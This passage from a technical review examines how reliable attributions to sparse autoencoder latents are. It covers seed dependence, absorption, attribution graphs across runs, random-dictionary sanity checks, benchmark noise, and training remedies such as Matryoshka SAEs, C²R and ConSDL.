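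The trained SAEs behave much like this. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan repeated the ablations of the top 50 latents but removed only the part of each contribution perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction along PC1 intact. This produced 97.5% of the original total effect. Only about 1% of a dictionary's latents jointly reconstruct PC1.

These latents don't span the same subspace in every run either. Delisle and Tan measured the agreement between the subspaces of the latents most aligned with PC1, where 1 means identical. The agreement was higher than for random subspaces of the same size, but far from complete. In GPT-2 it was 0.68, compared with 0.59 for random subspaces. In Pythia-6.9B, where the subspaces were much smaller, it was 0.27, compared with 0.03.

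The proof also suggests why ReLU SAEs are more reproducible. A TopK rule limits the number of active latents but not the size of their values, so it allows all three rows of the table whenever at least two latents can be active. A penalty on the sum of the values favors the single latent along $v$, which has a sum of 1 instead of 2. Delisle and Tan prove that, for unit decoder directions, only latents pointing exactly along the activation reach the minimum.

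In a test on GPT-2, adding such a penalty to TopK SAEs raised the shared portion of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. The shared portion of the whole dictionary rose only from 46% to 57%, so massive activations explain the disagreement at the top of the ranking much better than they explain seed dependence in general.

The problem also affects gradient-based scores. When Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2 latents by integrated gradients, the dictionaries shared only 7% of their top 50. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 accounts for less of the variance, the overlap was 87% with ablation but 34% with integrated gradients.

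A comparison between two similar prompts may be less vulnerable, because massive activations are often nearly the same whatever the input, and a latent whose value does not change between the prompts receives no credit. A test by Delisle and Tan gives some evidence for this. They replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values of the same latent instead of zero, and the shared portion of the top 50 rose to 83% in GPT-2. In Pythia-1.4B it was still only 27.5%, so avoiding zero ablation is not always enough.

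### The same direction with different activations

So far, two latents have counted as the same mainly because their decoder directions were similar. But a latent's attribution score, $(g \cdot d_i)\, \Delta z_i$, depends on its value as well as its direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, measure the similarity of the values of latents $j$ and $k$ over many inputs as

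$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\, \mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}} .$$

The activation similarity of two latents is 1 if their values are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity does not constrain activation similarity. Even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, one similarity can be 1 while the other is 0.

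In a simple example, activations are $p + s$ on half of the inputs and $p + t$ on the rest, with $p$, $s$ and $t$ perpendicular. A dictionary may have two latents with direction $p$, each firing on only one half, along with latents for $s$ and $t$. If two runs both learn this dictionary, the first-half latent for $p$ in one run has the same direction as the second-half latent for $p$ in the other, but the two never fire on the same input.

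Conversely, latents from two runs can always have the same value but perpendicular directions. This happens when two perpendicular parts $p$ and $c$ always occur together in equal amounts, and one run has a latent for $p$ while the other has a latent for $c$.

A good matching algorithm would find better partners in these examples, but absorption can still lead it to match latents that fire on different inputs. Suppose one run learns a separate latent for "starts with S", with direction $p$, and the other learns a latent for the same feature that doesn't fire on "short". The second latent still has decoder direction $p$, but its encoder direction is $p - c$, where $c$ represents the word "short". The decoder similarity is 1 and the encoder similarity is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the rule of Paulo and Belrose counts the two latents as shared. Yet on "short", the first can receive most of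 the attribution while the second receives none.

Activation similarity may not reveal this disagreement either, because it averages over inputs. If one latent is silent on 20 of 100 equally common S words, and both latents otherwise have the value 1, their activation similarity is $0.8/\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. Finding the disagreement requires comparing attribution scores on the prompts under study.

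Suvorikova and colleagues also consider how latents affect the model's output. If the output changes linearly with the activation, the similarity of two latents' effects equals their activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions after the rest of the model has transformed them. Latents that never fire together therefore have an effect similarity of zero, however similar their directions are. Two perpendicular latents can have identical effects if the rest of the model maps both directions to the same change in the output.

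### Attribution graphs from two seeds

An attribution graph might be more stable across training runs than the latents in it. Even if two runs divide a concept among their latents differently, the edges could still agree once one run's latents are translated into the other's. Li tested this on Pythia-70M with eight pairs of TopK SAEs at layers 3 and 4, where each SAE had 16,384 latents with 32 active at a time. In six pairs, the two SAEs were trained from different seeds. In the other two pairs, they had the same starting weights but received the training data in a different order.

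Li's graph is a matrix $W = E J D$. The columns of $D$ are the decoder directions at layer 3, the rows of $E$ are the encoder directions at layer 4, and $J$ contains the derivatives of the model's block between those layers. Each entry of $W$ estimates how much one earlier latent changes the score of one later latent.

To translate between runs A and B, Li writes each direction of A as a combination of a few directions of B, with nonnegative weights:

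$$D_A \approx D_B M, \qquad E_A \approx N E_B, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad W_A \approx N W_B M .$$

If the combinations were exact, the graphs would translate exactly, even if no latent in A had a counterpart in B. Li scores the translation $\widehat{W}_A$ by how much of the original graph it reproduces, with sums over token positions:

$$s = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert W_A - \widehat{W}_A \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert W_A \rVert^2} .$$

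A score of 1 is perfect, and a graph with no edges would score 0. The table gives averages over pairs of different seeds.

| Part of A's graph to reproduce | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| All latents | Sparse combinations | 0.57 |
| Latents selected in A | Sparse combinations of any latents in B | 0.85 |
| Latents selected in A | Sparse combinations, keeping only latents selected in B | 0.47 |

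Sparse combinations of B's decoder directions match those in A far better than single directions do, as one would expect if the runs divide the same content differently. A single direction from B was enough to match only 20% of the decoder directions in A. Counting matched latents therefore understates how much two graphs have in common.

The last two rows are closer to what researchers inspect, since attribution graphs normally show only active latents. Most of the graph for A's selected latents can be rebuilt from B, but the score falls by 0.38 when B's graph keeps only its own selected latents. For example, a latent in A may be an equal combination of two latents in B. If only one of those two is selected at a certain token, B's graph is missing half of the combination there.

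Li found that most of the drop comes from latents in B that narrowly missed selection. Adding back the tenth of unselected latents nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. But a tenth of the unselected latents is over 1,600, and the SAE selects only 32, so the missing part of the graph is not confined to the few latents closest to the cutoff.

The two runs with the same starting weights had a similar drop of 0.34. Fixing the initial weights would therefore not remove the problem, because the order of the training data also matters. Paulo and Belrose kept that order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so their figures may understate how much independent runs differ.

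The score is a limited measure of credit. It squares the matrix entries, so a few large derivatives can dominate it, and it does not account for whether an edge affects the output. Li also trained these SAEs on a single small model.

### Latents near the selection cutoff

Li's results on interventions help explain why the cutoff matters so much. A latent's margin is the distance its score must move before the TopK rule changes its decision, if all other scores stay the same. When at least $k + 1$ scores are positive, it is

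$$\mu_j = \begin{cases} p_j - \theta_{k+1} & \text{if latent } j \text{ is selected,} \\ p_j - \theta_k & \text{if it is not,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta_k$ is the $k$-th largest score. Selected latents have positive margins and unselected latents negative ones. On the public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, the nearest unselected latent typically missed the cutoff by only 0.008 to 0.018.

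This is why zeroing one latent so often changes which latents the next layer selects. Even reducing a latent's value by 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases. When zeroing changed the selection, the latents that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in latent values. Their values typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as their scores. In the ReLU SAEs, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

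These jumps occur in the dictionary, and the model's activation may hardly change. For example, if an SAE selects only one of two latents with perpendicular directions, an intervention that changes the activation from $(1.00, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1.00)$ can switch which latent it selects.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.00, 0.99) | (0.99, 1.00) | (−0.01, 0.01) |
| Reconstruction | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) | (−1.00, 1.00) |
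| Error term | (0, 0.99) | (0.99, 0) | (0.99, −0.99) |

The reconstruction changes 100 times as much as the activation, and the change in the error term cancels nearly all of that change. With a gradient of $(1, 0.2)$, the latents receive −1.0 and 0.2 and the error term receives 0.792, for a total effect of −0.008. The signed error share is −9,900% and the absolute error share is 40%, and a reader could not tell from either that the total effect is close to zero.

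Li proves a general version of this, so when a tiny intervention swaps latents with clearly different directions, the error term must change to offset the swap.

Leaving out the change in the error term also causes large errors over several layers. Li predicted the effect of an intervention on latents two blocks later by converting the predicted change in the middle layer's latents back into an activation. This left out the change in the middle layer's error term and gave a relative error of 0.884, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. Predicting selection changes in the middle layer raised the error to 0.999. Passing the whole activation change through both blocks, without going through the middle dictionary, reduced it to 0.053.

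The model's output also seems to depend much less on these changes than the latent values suggest. In the subject-verb agreement test, where better predictions of the latents had led to worse predictions of the output, newly selected latents accounted for only 8% of an intervention's effect. On the public TopK pairs, newly selected latents accounted for 33% to 39% of the squared change in latent values when zeroing changed which latents were selected. A graph can therefore show a large change in the latents when the change in the model is small.

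The one public pair of SAEs in this test is available for only one random seed, so the test cannot show whether the choice of verb would be attributed to the same latents in SAEs trained from another seed.

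## Checks and remedies for attributions to latents

The first thing to report is how much of the effect the explanation covers. A dictionary's error share is too generous for this, because researchers usually label a few latents and leave out the rest. If $K$ is the set of latents that the explanation names, the estimated effect is

$$g \cdot \Delta x = \sum_{i \in K} (g \cdot d_i)\, \Delta z_i + \sum_{i \notin K} (g \cdot d_i)\, \Delta z_i + g \cdot \Delta e .$$

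Suppose the named latents contribute 0.5 to an effect, the omitted latents 0.3 and the error term 0.2. The error share is 20%, but the explanation leaves out half of the effect. Reporting the omitted latents and the error term separately is useful because researchers can go back and label the omitted latents. The replacement and completeness scores of a pruned attribution graph combine the two. Reporting these contributions does not reveal absorption or any effect that the gradient misses.

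### Ablating the error terms separately

Ablation can reveal effects that a gradient misses, but one ablation is not enough to divide credit between the latents and the error terms. For example, if a model's logit for the correct verb is 5 higher than its logit for the incorrect one, researchers could ablate the latents, the error terms or both.

| | Error terms kept | Error terms ablated |
|---|---|---|
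| Latents kept | 5 | 1 |
| Latents ablated | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the error terms causes a loss of 4 logits and ablating the latents causes a loss of 5, although only 5 can be lost in total. The losses overlap because the behavior needs both parts, as it did in the grammar circuit of Marks and colleagues. One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each part's effect over the order of removal. Removing the error terms loses 4 logits if the latents are still there and none if they are already gone, so the error terms receive 2 of the 5 logits, or 40%, rather than the 80% a researcher might have reported from the first ablation alone.

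The four measurements don't show what the error terms contain, or whether ablation did harm by creating abnormal inputs. Swapping in the error terms from an input with the opposite property, as in the follow-up to the grammar experiment, gives better evidence on both points. A dictionary with feature absorption would still pass all of these tests if its reconstruction were perfect.

### Repeating the attribution at the same token

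Absorption and splitting are easier to notice when researchers repeat the attribution with dictionaries of other sizes and seeds. They should compare attribution scores on the prompts under study, not just decoder directions. Disagreement shows that the attribution depends on the dictionary, but agreement is weaker evidence that the attribution is right, because dictionaries trained with the same objective can have the same flaw. For example, training for sparsity favors absorption in every run.

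Repeating an attribution with a second dictionary can also produce disagreement that has little to do with the latents. Researchers often measure a latent's general importance by ablating it at the token where it activates most strongly, but Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the dictionary determines this token. Suppose matching latents in two dictionaries both have an effect of 2 on the token "Paris" and 0.5 on the token "Rome". If one activates most strongly on "Paris" and the other on "Rome", their measured importance will differ fourfold even though their effects on each token are identical.

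To measure the problem, Noël trained six TopK SAEs on each of two models. The six started from the same weights, so that their latents would correspond, but each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the data. On Gemma-2-2B, two of these SAEs gave the same token for only 13.9% of latents, compared with 3.5% if the tokens had been picked at random from those where each latent fires.

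Noël then calculated how much of the variance in measured effects came from latents having different effects in different dictionaries.

| Model | Each dictionary's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement disappeared once all the dictionaries used the same tokens. With another rule for choosing the shared tokens, the figure for Gemma-3-1B was 6.3%, so the size of the correction is uncertain for that model. Differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary were much larger, accounting for 67.4% of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, agreement on the token fell from 18.1% to 10.0% as the evaluation text grew sixteenfold.

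Public dictionaries have the same problem. Across 15 pairs of Gemma Scope dictionaries, matched latents fired most strongly on the same token in 30% to 48% of cases. The variance results are less general, because only 55% of the latents in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B fired on a shared token in all six SAEs. Using shared tokens makes measurements comparable but doesn't show which token best represents a latent. The problem affects attribution on a chosen prompt less, because the researcher usually picks the position, such as the last token of a relative clause.

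Noël also recommends dividing an ablation's effect by the size of the change that the ablation makes. Doing so reversed a comparison between the rarest latents of a trained dictionary and equally rare latents of a random one. The trained latents typically had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones before the division and 1.69 times afterwards.

### Crediting groups

If individual latents change between dictionaries but their combined contribution does not, it makes sense to attribute the effect to the group. Grouping a general latent with the latents that absorbed it can recover the attribution that absorption spread among them, but the group's total also includes the effects of anything else those latents represent.

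The main danger is choosing the group after seeing the scores, because adding enough latents can produce almost any total. Researchers should choose a grouping rule, such as decoder similarity, before seeing the scores, and compare the result with random groups that have the same size and fire equally often. They should use the same control for a subspace, especially one as large as that of the unstable latents in GPT-2.

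### Dictionaries with random parts

Neither a group nor a single latent deserves much credit if a partly random dictionary does as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such controls:

- The Frozen Decoder SAE keeps its random decoder directions and trains only the rest.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder SAE lets each decoder direction move, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
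- The Frozen Encoder SAE keeps its random encoder directions and learns only thresholds and a decoder.

The controls and ordinary SAEs were trained on the same 500 million tokens, mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. To measure interpretability, one language model described a latent and another used the description to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing tested how well the most relevant latent could classify texts by topic, language or sentiment. Guessing scores 0.50 on this test.

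The test of causal editing used a benchmark called RAVEL. For example, a trained mask selects which latents of "Paris" should take their values from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan. The score averages how well the edit changes the country and how well it preserves other attributes, such as the language people speak in Paris.

The controls' headline scores were 0.87 for interpretability (compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 for sparse probing (compared with 0.72) and 0.73 for causal editing (compared with 0.72), but no single control achieved all three. These are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

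| Test | Trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.852 | 0.570 | 0.785 | 0.475 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.659 | 0.638 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.849 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.728 | 0.641 |

The control with the best single-latent probing score was much worse at editing, and the control that was best at editing was worse at probing. Across several settings, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30.

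The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction is extremely unlikely to lie within the allowed distance of any random starting direction. However, a latent can represent part of a feature without pointing straight at it. If $u$ is the random direction and $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the constraint allows

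$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,f .$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. The Frozen Decoder controls directions more strictly, but training still determines when its latents fire, and sparse probing uses only the latents' values.

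An edit that changes nothing can get an editing score close to 0.5, because it leaves every other attribute alone. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE reconstructed nothing and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore weak evidence that the dictionaries are equally good. The similar scores of the trained and Soft-Frozen SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more informative, because both are well above 0.5.

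Korznikov and colleagues argue that their results also count against attributions to groups of latents, since the controls came within 3% to 8% of trained SAEs when probes used five latents. But at layer 12, moving from one latent to five increased the trained SAE's lead over the Soft-Frozen Decoder from 0.06 to 0.13 and over the Frozen Decoder from 0.03 to 0.05, so groups of trained latents seem to contain something that the controls lack.

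A successful intervention shows that the combined change to the latents moved the activation in a direction the model uses. It does not show that any of the latents corresponds to a feature, because a search over tens of thousands of partly random latents can also find a combination that works. The causal effect is real either way, but researchers can credit it to what the dictionary learned only if the same search does worse in a control dictionary. RAVEL changes many latents at once, so this result is weaker evidence about ablating one latent chosen in advance.

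Later papers partly support these criticisms and partly limit them. Noël treats the result as one of several signs that current tests cannot separate trained dictionaries from matched controls. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations with 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that standard SAEs recovered features well when the dictionary was small and features were about equally common, but poorly when there were many features or some were rare. Nobody knows which of these conditions real activations resemble.

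### How reliable the benchmarks are

Two dictionaries can also get the same score because the test is too noisy to separate them. Chanin ran the SAEBench tests on a single Gemma Scope SAE with five random seeds and calculated that a difference between two scores is unlikely to be noise if it exceeds 0.035 for probing with one latent or 0.016 for interpretability. The probing gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is therefore within the noise of single runs, but the interpretability gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is not. Korznikov and colleagues still found no significant difference in probing between those two SAEs after averaging over three seeds, but this is weak evidence that the SAEs perform equally because the test is noisy.

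Two other tests have more serious problems. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether ablating latents removes a bias from a classifier, and Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether ablation damages one classifier without harming others. With 500 latents ablated, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin advises against using either test.

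He also trained four similar Matryoshka SAE variants with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The best of the other tests was a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. This matters because the evidence for the training remedies below often consists of small differences on SAEBench.

### Training on the model's output

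Ordinary SAE training takes no account of which directions affect the output. In 2024, Dan Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end training, which puts the reconstruction into the model and penalizes the change in its output probabilities:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{x})\big) + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

They reported that the resulting SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active latents. The error term can still be large, but training pushes it into directions that have little effect on the output. A reconstruction might produce the right output through steps in later layers that the model normally doesn't use, so one variant penalizes changes in later activations as well.

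End-to-end training addresses the cause of some large error shares, but only on average. A rare behavior contributes little to the training loss, so its error share could stay large. There is also no reason to expect end-to-end training to remove absorption, because a dictionary with absorption that gives the same reconstruction as one without it also gives the same output.

### Matryoshka SAEs and a distilled core

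Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by requiring part of the dictionary to work alone. Training adds up the errors of several reconstructions, each from the first $m$ latents:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 .$$

Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,000 latents and the "short" latent comes later. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on the word "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,000 latents loses the information about the first letter, and its error rises. Training therefore pushes the "starts with S" latent to keep firing. This pressure is absent when both latents are in the same part of the dictionary.

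In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with BatchTopK over five seeds, using dictionaries with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. The absorption rate fell from 0.191 to 0.036. The number of latents needed per letter was already close to one and hardly changed, going from 1.10 to 1.07. A score for how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output fell from 0.962 to 0.960. That seems a small loss, although the score is relative to zeroing the whole activation, which is a lenient standard.

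Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use attribution to choose latents worth keeping. After each training run, they score a latent at every token by

$$\left| z_i \; g \cdot d_i \right| ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the next-token loss. They take the 99th percentile over tokens, then keep the smallest set of latents with 90% of the total score. The next run starts with these latents' encoder directions, which stay fixed, and retrains everything else. After seven runs on Gemma-2-2B, 197 latents had survived selection in both of the last two.

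When Martin-Linares and Ling trained a new SAE with this core, the SAE kept using it throughout training, whereas a random core of the same size became almost inactive. SAEs with the distilled core improved on several benchmarks, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but their interpretability scores dropped sharply when few latents could be active.

Distillation does not yet solve seed dependence. The new SAEs agree on the core's encoder directions because Martin-Linares and Ling copied them. A proper test would repeat the distillation from another starting dictionary and check whether it selects similar latents. Thresholds and decoder directions also change with each retraining, so the same core latent can receive different credit.

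A related idea is to train many SAEs separately and pool the latents that recur. Given the reappearance rates that Gerasimov and colleagues report for their main TopK setup, such a pool would leave out almost half of the dictionary. Whatever the omitted latents had represented would move into the error term unless retraining recovered it. Attributions would then agree better partly because the content on which they differed no longer had latents. Pooling could also preserve absorption if the same absorbing latents appear in every run.

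### Penalizing similar latents across a batch

The method of Jin and colleagues, cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), changes the penalty instead of the structure of the dictionary. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j(i)$ with the most similar decoder direction. In a dictionary with $w$ latents, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{w} \sum_{i} \rho_i^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert \right),$$

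where $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the pair, or zero if it is negative, and $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ over a batch of inputs.

The earlier absorption example shows why this might work. We can assume that there are 100 words that begin with S, that five of them are "short", and that each feature has the value 1.

| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of latent values | 105 | 102.1 |
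| $\lVert Z \rVert$ of the general latent plus $\lVert Z \rVert$ of the specific latent | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Weight $\rho^2$ | 0 | 0.5 |

The new penalty discourages absorption, which an ordinary penalty on the sum of values encourages. The norms alone don't always rise with absorption, especially if the specific feature is common. Jin and colleagues prove that the norms rise under a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

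On Gemma-2-2B, C²R reduced absorption and splitting compared with BatchTopK without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reduced both further in the main comparison. Jin and colleagues also report that C²R latents overlap less, but the penalty partly trains for this, and some of their downstream evidence comes from the two tests that Chanin advises against. They acknowledge that the penalty may suppress real features that have similar directions.

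### Sparse coding for consistent dictionaries

Choi and colleagues address seed dependence directly. They suspect that runs diverge partly because an encoder computes latent values in one quick step, and its mistakes then distort the decoder during training. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the values that solve

$$\min_{z \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i z_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

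It then adjusts the nonzero values without the penalty to correct their shrinkage, and updates the decoder. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from having nearly the same direction.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on two language models and two image models, with up to 12,288 latents. Across seeds, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and matched latents' values had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the average of six other SAE types, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best other type on each measure. The gain in the correlation of latents' values also matters for attribution scores. Reconstruction was about as good as with the other types.

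However, a larger ConSDL dictionary can divide the credit differently from a smaller one. In an image model, one latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, including latents for fur, tails and puppies. Latents split this way more often in ConSDL than in ReLU or TopK SAEs. Choi and colleagues regard the splitting as finer detail, but an attribution that is stable across seeds could still change with dictionary size. The search also slows training, and Choi and colleagues tested no model with billions of parameters.

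### What each remedy has improved

A dash in the table means that none of the results above tests the point. The error-term column covers reconstruction or output in general, because none of these results shows what share of a particular behavior is due to the error term.

| Remedy | Error term | Splitting | Absorption | Seed dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end training | Tested: output preserved better | — | — | — |
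| Matryoshka SAE | Tested: output preserved slightly less well | Tested: little change in latents per letter | Tested: large reduction | Tested in an image model: less consistent than ConSDL |
| Distilled core | — | — | Tested: further reduction in one model | Not tested: encoder directions copied between runs |
| C²R | Tested: no worse than BatchTopK | Tested: reduced | Tested: reduced, but less than with Matryoshka | Not tested: five seeds used to check scores, not to match latents |
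| ConSDL | Tested: similar reconstruction | Tested: more division in larger dictionaries | — | Tested: improved in small models |
| Pool of stable latents | Not tested: probably larger | — | — | Not tested: lower by selection |
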